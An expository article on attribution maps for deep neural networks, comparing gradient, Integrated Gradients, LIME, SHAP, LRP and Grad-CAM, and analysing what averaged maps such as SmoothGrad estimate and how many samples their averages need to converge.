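# Whether attribution maps explain deep networks, and what the convergence of averaged maps shows

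## What an attribution map is and what trusting one could mean

An attribution map gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to one output. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. In a text classifier, the features are words. Researchers developed these maps because a deep neural network outputs a prediction without a reason that a person could read. A doctor might use a map to see which part of a scan raised the score for a disease, and a developer might use one to find out why a model fails.

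Dozens of methods compute these maps, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so the maps can't be checked against them to settle the disagreement.

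### What the network computes

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in every colour. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the sums. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function that always gives the same output for the same input.

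The last layer outputs one number per class, the class score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw scores of a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Below, f(x) is the score of one chosen class on the input x = (x₁, …, x_d).

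The gradient with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain it with a single pixel. If raising one of its colour values from 232 to 233, with the rest of the image unchanged, lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%, the slope for that value is roughly −0.1 percentage points per step. The gradient contains the exact slopes, which such estimates approach as the step shrinks towards zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all of them.

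### The basic methods

The simplest map is the gradient, which gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ. Simonyan's group used its magnitude, and for colour images took the largest magnitude among a pixel's colour channels. They reasoned that close to a given image the network behaves almost like a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. But the gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have changed the output.

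Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to show why the multiplication matters. Suppose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which correctly ranks the second investment as the better place for the next dollar. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which correctly ranks the first investment as the larger contributor to the final 115,000 dollars.

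Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan's group introduced, needs a baseline: a reference input, such as a black image, with which the method compares the input at hand. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. (If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over it replaces f(x′).) For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so x gets a score of 2 · ½ = 1, which is the full increase in f.

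*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME switches off random parts of the input x, typically words or patches of similar pixels, records the outputs of the network f, and fits a simple model g to them, usually a linear one with few terms. The fit minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). L is the squared difference between f and g over the samples, πₓ gives more weight to samples close to x, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

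SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words: let the features arrive one by one in random order, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over the orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one solution within a broad class of additive methods has a certain set of desirable properties, and it is the Shapley value. The theorem leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent.

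Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. In the basic rule, a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ shares it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

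Under the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two inputs that contributed 6 and −2 to a neuron receive 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance. The fractions sum to one, so relevance is conserved, but a single fraction can exceed one and grows without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. Other LRP rules reduce this problem by treating positive and negative contributions separately or by adding a small constant to the denominator. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input in networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest of several values).

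*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that each respond to some pattern at each place in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. The result is enlarged to the size of the image to give a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised the score.

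### One function, several maps

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₁ equals 6 + 2 = 8 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

The slope for x₁ is x₂ + 1 = 4 and the slope for x₂ is x₁ = 2, so gradient times input gives 2 · 4 = 8 and 3 · 2 = 6. Integrated Gradients uses the path (2α, 3α) from the baseline. Along this path, the slope for x₁ is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5, and the slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1. The scores are therefore 2 · 2.5 = 5 and 3 · 1 = 3.

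| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Every row is correct. The rows differ because of how they handle the product x₁·x₂, which contributes 6 only when both factors are present. Gradient times input credits the full 6 to each factor and so counts it twice, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value split it evenly. With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ does not change, so it gets no credit and the ranking flips. LIME can also match more than one row. If it sets features to zero, gives the four on-off combinations equal weight and drops the complexity penalty, the fit is (5, 3). As the weight on the fully blanked input shrinks to zero, the fit approaches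 (8, 6).

Sundararajan's group tried to choose among the rows on principle. They listed axioms that any attribution method ought to satisfy and argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural method to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new characterisations, each for a stated class of methods. Axioms still do not remove the choice. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits everything to x₁ and the Shapley value gives each feature one half, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a map has meaning only together with the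 baseline, path or sampling scheme behind it. For example, the scores (0, 6) in the table would mislead anyone who did not know the baseline.

### A report about the model or about the world

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

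This map was correct and useful as a description of the classifier, because it showed that the classifier relied on a pattern that would fail on posts from anywhere else, but it was worthless as evidence about atheism. A heatmap on a medical scan can likewise be read as a claim about the model, that certain pixels raised the score for a disease, or as a claim about the patient, that the tissue under those pixels is diseased. The second reading also assumes that the model responds to the disease and not to something that merely accompanied it in the training data.

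Sometimes the formula itself is ambiguous. Suppose f(x) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and both average zero. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) depend on how a feature is made absent. One way is to replace it with values drawn from the data while holding the other feature fixed, which Sarpong and Commey call the interventional choice in their survey. This gives (1, 0), a correct description of the function. The conditional choice instead takes the average output given the features that are present. Since x₂ reveals x₁, the scores become (½, ½), which describes how informative the two features are under the distribution that produced the data.

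Statisticians have argued for both. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) here. The case for the interventional version seems stronger for someone checking what a model does, since a score for a feature the function ignores can only mislead. Neither version shows that changing x₁ in reality would change anything besides the model's output.

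"The model" can mean either the function a network computes or the particular network that computes it. Two networks with different weights may compute exactly the same function. Gradients, and everything built from gradients alone, are then identical for both, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP maps can differ. They consider this a defect, though someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output might not.

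### The questions inside "can it be trusted"

An attribution map is repeatable if the same procedure gives exactly the same map again. Gradient maps are repeatable because nothing in their computation is random. LIME draws random samples, so two runs on one prediction can yield different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Drawing more samples reduces it. Repeatability is different from stability, which means that the map changes little under changes that should not matter, such as faint noise in the image or a new random seed in training. A gradient map is repeatable but may still look quite different after a change to the image that no viewer would notice.

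A program that only traced the outlines in a photograph would also return the same drawing every time, and the drawing would often look sensible. A separate test, model sensitivity, therefore checks whether the map depends on what the network learned and on which class it is supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues took one image and computed LRP maps for two classes, Persian cat and King Charles spaniel, using a rule that passes back only positive contributions. The two maps were almost identical, so they did not show what distinguished the cat score from the dog score.

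When most people call a map correct, they mean that it is faithful, meaning that the features with high scores are the ones the output depends on. No map of the small function above is fully faithful. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 8, setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 6, and setting both to zero lowers it by 8. To match all three drops, the two scores would have to be 8 and 6 but add up to 8. Ancona and colleagues proved that for the methods they compared, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one form of LRP, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how features are removed. A map can also be exact without being faithful. The gradient gives the true slopes, but Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anyone wants to know why a network made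 its prediction for this image and not for one infinitesimally different.

Another check is to compare a map with a known answer, but ordinary photographs don't have one, and the usual substitutes are poor. One substitute is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the score falls inside it. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network can also use context, and in their image of a cabbage butterfly some of the score falls on the leaf. They could not find an empirical test that distinguished the method's errors from the model's. Visual judgement is worse, because people favour maps that match their expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn, and a faithful map of a network that relies on unexpected features should look odd.

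Trust also concerns what a user may conclude from a map. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A doctor with one patient needs the first kind of trust, while a hospital choosing between two models needs the second, and even a good map covers only one input. A map can also help with a limited task while other questions about it stay open. In the user studies of *Grad-CAM*, the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. This makes the maps useful, but it does not establish that they show why either network decided as it did.

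### Why people average maps

Single gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like static. Averaging is the obvious remedy, and Simonyan and colleagues already used it when they introduced these maps, averaging over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages over copies with random noise added and reports maps that look more coherent. In medical imaging, practitioners often run a model on several altered versions of one image, such as a tissue slide with shifted colours, and each version has its own map, so these maps can be averaged too.

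*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies both cases. It proves bounds on how far the average of m maps is likely to lie from the limit it approaches as m grows. These bounds bear on repetition, since a second batch of samples will give nearly the same average if m is large. Does this convergence also make the average a better explanation of the prediction?

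The function x₁·x₂ + x₁ shows why one might hesitate to trust an averaged map just because it converges. If we add independent random noise with mean zero to both inputs at (2, 3) and average over many samples, the gradients converge to (4, 2) and the gradient-times-input scores converge to (8, 6). More samples bring each average closer to its own limit but don't change the distance between the two limits.

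## What an averaged map estimates

An averaged map starts with one input x and a rule for making random variants of it. Let x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ be m independent variants from a distribution Q, and let A(f, x⁽ⁱ⁾) be the attribution map of the model f at the i-th variant. The averaged map is

(1/m) · Σᵢ A(f, x⁽ⁱ⁾)

As the number of samples m grows, the averaged map converges to the expected map E[A(f, X)], where X is a random variant drawn from Q. This limit exists if the scores have a finite mean. The gradients of a ReLU network do, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and its gradients are therefore bounded. The difference between the averaged map and the expected map is the sampling error, and extra samples can reduce only this error.

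The expected map depends on the model, the attribution method and Q. Doubling the noise, or shifting the colours of an image instead of adding noise, changes the quantity being estimated. The choice of Q therefore needs its own justification.

### What can vary between samples

The same definition works if something other than the input varies, such as the network's weights.

| What varies | Example | Question the expected map answers |
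|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | SmoothGrad, SmoothLRP | What are the scores on average around this input? |
| Colour and brightness | Test-time augmentation | Which pixels score highly across lighting or staining conditions? |
| Noise on the weights | NoiseGrad | Which pixels score highly across networks close to this one? |
| The baseline | Integrated Gradients with random baselines | What separates this input from a typical one? |
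| The set of features present | Sampled Shapley values | What does a feature add, averaged over what is already there? |
| The input itself | Mean map over a dataset | Which features does the model respond to in a population? |

SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. SmoothLRP, which Raulf and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages LRP maps over the same kind of noise.

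Test-time augmentation runs the model on altered copies of one image. Binder and colleagues make these copies by multiplying brightness by a random factor between 0.875 and 1.125, contrast by 0.5 to 1.5 and saturation by 0.8 to 1.2, and by shifting hue by up to 0.1 in either direction. Their analysis leaves out geometric changes such as rotations, which would put a different part of the object at the same pixel position. A brightness change alters all the pixels together, while SmoothGrad's noise alters each one separately, so a network can be sensitive to one and barely affected by the other.

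The average of these maps can differ from the map of the average prediction. Suppose f(x) = x² and x = 1, and the augmentation multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The gradients at the two copies are 1 and 3, which average to 2. But the average prediction is (0.25x² + 2.25x²)/2 = 1.25x², whose slope at x = 1 is 2.5. If a hospital acts on the averaged prediction, the slope of the function it uses is 2.5.

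Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2022), in *NoiseGrad*, leave the input unchanged and multiply every weight by a random factor with mean 1. As the number of perturbed networks grows, their averaged gradient approaches the gradient of their average output. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. With ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 90%, that means noise that lowers accuracy to 86%. Their FusionGrad method perturbs both weights and inputs, with half the usual noise on each.

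Averaging over baselines can change which feature ranks first. For the function x₁·x₂ + x₁ at (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (5, 3) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 6) with baseline (2, 0). If the two baselines are equally likely, the expected map is (2.5, 4.5), which ranks x₂ first, while baseline (0, 0) alone ranks x₁ first. The expected scores sum to 7, the output of 8 minus the average baseline output of 1. The Shapley values for baseline (0, 0), which are also 5 and 3, are averages over the order in which the features are added. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 6. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 8.

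Averaging maps over a dataset can hide what each map shows. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a network that recognises a ball. A white ball on a dark background would have positive gradients, and a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones. Over a dataset with both, the signed gradients could average to nearly zero even though the network uses the ball's contrast in every image.

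### The gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad's limit has a simple description. Define a new function by averaging the model's output over the noise:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε from N(0, σ²I)

This is a blurred version of f. The blur applies to the function and not to the photograph: the output at each input becomes a weighted average of the outputs at inputs around it. To find the slope of f_σ for feature i, move x by a small step h along that feature:

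[f_σ(x + h·eᵢ) − f_σ(x)] / h = E[ (f(x + h·eᵢ + ε) − f(x + ε)) / h ]

As h shrinks, the left side becomes the slope of f_σ and the fraction on the right becomes the slope of f at the noisy input. Hence

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right side is SmoothGrad's expected map, so that map is exactly the gradient of the blurred model. Taking the limit is valid for a ReLU network because its slopes are bounded and the noisy input lands on a kink with probability zero.

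Take f(x) = max(0, x) at x = −0.5, where the gradient is 0. At a noisy copy of x, the slope is 1 if the noise carries the copy above zero and 0 otherwise, so the expected map is the probability of crossing zero. For σ = 0.5, the copy has to move up by at least one standard deviation, which has probability 0.159. For σ = 1, half a standard deviation is enough, and the probability is 0.309. All three numbers are correct slopes at x = −0.5, but only 0 is the slope of the original function. The other two are slopes of two different blurred functions.

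The noise level can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose we add a second feature, so that f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) + 0.2·x₂, and keep x₁ at −0.5. The score of x₂ is 0.2 at every noise level. x₂ ranks above x₁ when σ = 0.5 and below it when σ = 1.

NoiseGrad perturbs the weights, which gives a different result. The same one-dimensional function can be written as max(0, w·x) with w = 1. If NoiseGrad multiplies w by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the slope at x = −0.5 stays at 0 unless the factor is negative. That happens about once in 3.5 million draws, so NoiseGrad's limit at this point is practically 0.

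SmoothLRP's limit generally differs from the LRP map of a blurred network. For the single neuron max(0, x) at x = −0.5, the basic LRP rule passes back the whole output, so the average over noise with σ = 1 is E[max(0, x + ε)] = 0.198. Gradient times input equals basic LRP on the original function, and on the blurred function it gives −0.5 · 0.309 = −0.154. The signs differ because the averaged LRP map multiplies by the noisy inputs, while the map of the blurred model multiplies by the original input.

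Averaging can also erase a feature from the map. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, half the noisy copies have slope −1 and half have slope 1, so the expected map is 0 at every noise level, although any change in x raises the output. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, trace this to symmetry. Around a given input, any function is the sum of an even part, which changes equally in both directions, and an odd part, which changes by opposite amounts. If the noise is symmetric, the averaged gradient depends only on the odd part, and |x| at 0 has none. Averaging the squared gradient gives 1 here, but squaring removes the sign that shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

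### The same limit from a local linear fit

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found a second route to SmoothGrad's limit that needs no gradients. Let a be a random input from a Gaussian distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ. The expected map is

E[∇f(a)] = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. If all features have independent noise of the same size, the score of feature i is simply cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ². A feature scores highly if the output tends to rise when the noise raises that feature.

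The formula comes from Stein's lemma, a fact about Gaussian distributions. In one dimension it takes a few lines. The Gaussian density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, and the boundary terms vanish because p falls off so fast:

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da = −∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ f(a)·(a − x)·p(a) da

The last integral is the covariance of a and f(a).

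Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for functions whose derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite mean, and their theorem for any function. Both statements are slightly too broad, because f must also have no jumps. For example, a model that outputs 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise has slope 0 at almost every point, so its averaged gradient is 0 even though its output covaries with x. The formula holds for the class scores of a ReLU network, which have no jumps, but fails for a decision tree or a hard yes-or-no decision.

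The covariance formula also gives the weights of a linear regression. Agarwal and colleagues define C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. It draws inputs from the same Gaussian, weights them equally and fits a linear function w·a + b to the model's outputs with no complexity penalty. With unlimited samples, the fit minimises E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the condition for w gives Σ·w = cov(a, f(a)), which has the same solution as above. Adding the penalty λ‖w‖² replaces Σ with Σ + λI. With equal noise on all features, this shrinks every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking.

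Tests of the equivalence used small networks on a simulated dataset, bankruptcy records of Polish companies and online shopping sessions. In all three, the distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME maps shrank as the number of samples grew. The result does not apply to the usual version of LIME for images, which switches whole patches off.

In the regression view, the expected map gives the slopes of the linear function that best predicts the model's output when all features vary randomly by about σ. That function may still predict badly. For max(0, x) at −0.5 with σ = 1, it accounts for about 56% of the variance in the output, and for |x| at 0 it accounts for none. SmoothGrad returns only the slopes, so a user can't tell a good fit from a useless one. A C-LIME user could compute how good the fit is from the samples used for the regression.

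### Whether the blurred model is the right one to explain

*SmoothGrad* defends smoothing by tracking how the class score's slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values change as an image moves along a short path. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classifies every image on the path correctly, but the slopes change sharply along the way. If a slope changes that much between images that look the same, its value at one exact image is partly an accident, and the average over a neighbourhood is more informative.

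A simple function shows how this can be right. Let f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.001, but the slope of f is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. Averaging the slope over noise in x with σ = 0.01 removes the swings and leaves a slope of 1. This averaged slope is the better guide to how f responds to a change of 0.1 in x.

However, the original, unblurred network makes the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing methods explain a substitute model and that the grain in raw gradient maps reflects the original network's real dependence on fine variations. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded the ReLU's kink was. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with ten random seeds each,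 the raw maps contained more fine grain on average the closer the activation was to a true ReLU. They define the explanation gap as the difference in grain between the original network's map and the substitute's.

This is good evidence that the grain comes from the trained function and not from a flaw in the computation of gradients. It doesn't establish that the grain matters much for the output, as the sine example shows. The experiment also suggests that one could avoid the dispute by training a smoother network and explaining it with its own gradient. Similarly, *SmoothGrad* reports that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner.

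The defence also has a problem with scale, because it concerns fluctuations over distances too small to see, while *SmoothGrad* recommends visible noise, at 10–20% of the range of pixel values. Bykov and colleagues found that noise of this size often pushes images across the decision boundary and lowers accuracy significantly. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from the steep region near the boundary. If so, averaging does much more than remove meaningless fluctuations.

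*SmoothGrad* leaves the matter open, saying that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision and that one cannot know this in advance. The paper's defence seems convincing for noise too small to see. At the recommended noise levels the objection seems stronger, at least for someone asking why the network gave this output for this image. The objection does not apply if a system averages its class scores over noisy copies before it decides, because the blurred function is then the model in use and SmoothGrad's limit is its true gradient.

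### Choosing the noise level

*SmoothGrad* chose its noise range of 10–20% by eye because there was no accepted way to measure the quality of a map. It notes that the best level depends on the image.

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random samples) of the gradient of a blurred network. Their formula separates the blurring kernel, which gives the weights of the average, from the sampling distribution, so one can draw samples from a different distribution and correct for it by reweighting the gradients. The kernel alone determines the limit, and the sampling distribution affects only how fast the estimate converges. With noise on the input, kernels of five shapes gave similar results, scoring between 0.67 and 0.70 on a measure of how well maps pick out the labelled object,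 compared with 0.64 for the raw gradient.

Zhou and colleagues choose σ so that 90% or 95% of the noise values stay within a distance r of zero, where r is the largest value in the dataset minus the mean. For pixels between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, this gives σ of about 0.30 or 0.26, which is more noise than *SmoothGrad* recommends. The rule is meant to keep samples inside the range of the data, but it is calculated for a pixel at the mean. A white pixel already has the largest possible value, so half of its noisy copies fall outside the range at any noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the probability of such out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad introduces, and proposes adaptive sampling to reduce it. Averaging more samples at the same σ wouldn't remove their effect, because the limit of the average includes the out-of-range inputs.

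The spectral analysis by Mehrpanah and colleagues explains why maps at different noise levels can disagree. They break the model into waves, with higher frequencies where the output changes faster as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so high frequencies dominate a raw gradient map. Averaging over Gaussian noise then damps high frequencies by the factor exp(−2π²σ²ω²), where ω is the frequency and σ is the noise's standard deviation. Together, these steps favour frequencies near 1/(2πσ) and suppress those far above or below. Doubling σ halves the favoured frequency, so a map at one noise level describes the model at one scale.

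They propose two remedies, both for squared gradients. One picks the noise level at which the band of favoured frequencies best matches the model's own. The other, SpectralLens, averages maps over many noise levels. The argument for both remedies applies the damping formula to squared gradients, but the formula seems not to hold for them in general, because squares cannot cancel when averaged. In the sine example, the average squared slope approaches 1.5 as the noise grows, while the squared slope without the sine is 1. With SpectralLens, the user doesn't have to pick a single σ but still has to choose how much weight each noise level gets, and that choice defines another expected map. Mehrpanah and colleagues also say that their "optimal" level extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

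*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Infidelity, the mismatch between the output changes a map predicts and the actual changes, first fell and then gradually rose. The maps' sensitivity to changes in the input kept falling, so the most stable maps were not the most accurate. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, also found that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable across training runs but moves them further from the raw gradient.

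The regression view suggests why some smoothing can reduce infidelity. A raw gradient predicts the effect of infinitesimal changes, whereas a blurred gradient is the best linear predictor for changes of about σ. A sensible σ would then match the size of the changes the user is asking about. If a scanner's readings vary by 2%, that variation is a clear reason to use 2% noise, but using 20% noise would need a different justification.

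## How fast averages of gradients, local fits and Shapley estimates converge

With the model, attribution method and noise fixed, the only remaining choice is the number of samples m. If the draws are independent and the scores have a finite mean, the averaged map converges by the law of large numbers. But the law gives no rate of convergence, and someone who runs SmoothGrad with its default of 50 samples needs to know how large the sampling error could be.

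### The number of samples for one score

Suppose one pixel's score has standard deviation s across samples. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of m scores has variance m·s² and their average has variance s²/m. The typical error is therefore s/√m, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into a limit on the probability of a large error:

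P(|error| ≥ ε) ≤ s² / (m·ε²)

Hoeffding's inequality uses the value range r, the gap between the largest and smallest possible score:

P(|error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²/r²)

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, solve both for m, given a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure probability δ. Chebyshev's inequality gives m ≥ s²/(δε²). For Hoeffding's, requiring 2·exp(−2mε²/r²) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

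m ≥ r²·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The table applies both formulas to a score between −1 and 1, so that r = 2, with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Failure probability δ | Chebyshev, s = 1 | Chebyshev, s = 0.2 | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 80 | 738 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,521 |

The standard deviation of such a score can be at most 1. With Hoeffding's inequality, near-certainty takes few extra samples because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With both Hoeffding's and Chebyshev's inequalities, m grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many samples. Chebyshev's inequality can need far fewer samples if the scores vary little, but it requires an upper limit on their variance, which people seldom have before they start sampling.

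### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume independent draws. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which never falls below ρ·s². Reusing one random baseline for all noisy copies of an image, for example, makes the scores correlated. The average still converges, but to the map for that one baseline.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the scores to be bounded, as the gradients of a ReLU network are. For unbounded scores with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality still applies. If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, the average converges more slowly than 1/√m, and without a finite mean it may not converge at all. For example, the ratio of two independent Gaussian variables with mean zero has no finite mean, and the average of a million such ratios is as spread out as a single ratio. Averaged attributions may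 therefore converge slowly or not at all when the attribution rule divides by a noisy quantity close to zero.

A common shortcut is to use a confidence interval based on the central limit theorem, since the average is roughly normally distributed when m is large. With s = 1 and a 95% interval, this gives a sample size of 384, compared with 738 from Hoeffding's inequality. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem holds only in the limit, and that the error at a finite m is unknown unless the distribution of the scores is known.

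The objection is serious for features that rarely matter. Suppose a pixel's slope is 100 in one of every 1,000 noisy copies and 0 in the rest, so its expected score is 0.1. With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that every sampled slope is 0. The estimated variance is then also 0, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single wrong value. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem, but with r = 100 it requires 7.4 million samples to get within 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality with the true variance requires 80,000.

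### From one pixel to the whole map

The figure of 738 samples in the table applies to one pixel chosen in advance. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 scores. If each score has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.1, an average of about 7,500 scores will be off by more than that.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of d errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is enough to allow each score a failure probability of δ/d. The sample size becomes r²·ln(2d/δ)/(2ε²), which is 3,123 for the whole image. Covering every pixel takes only modestly more samples because d also appears only inside the logarithm.

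Many theorems instead bound the Euclidean distance between the averaged map and the expected map, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. If all 150,528 scores are off by 0.1, this distance is about 39. Keeping the distance below ε by controlling each of the d scores separately requires every error to be below ε/√d, which multiplies the number of samples by d. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses this approach for the Shapley values of N training examples, estimated from T random orders. If the payoff has range r, its bound is T ≥ (2r²N/ε²)·ln(2N/δ).

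### SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

Agarwal and colleagues give a bound on the Euclidean distance for SmoothGrad. Let G be the greatest length that the model's gradient can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged map is within ε of the expected map if

m ≥ C·(G/ε)²·ln(d/δ)

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. The number of samples grows with the square of G/ε but only with the logarithm of the number of features.

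The proof they give seems to have a gap. It controls each score to within ε/√d, a step that ought to add a factor of d. The bound itself is sound, because an inequality in *Adalina*, by Li, Yu and Low (2026), supplies what is missing. It treats the whole vector at once, and applied to gradients it gives

m ≥ 4·(G/ε)²·ln(2/δ)

for any ε up to 1.5·G. The dimension disappears because a gradient of length G cannot be large at every pixel: its squared scores add up to G² however many pixels there are. For ε = 0.1·G and δ = 5%, the formula gives 1,476 samples. Controlling each score separately would take about 470 million for the image above.

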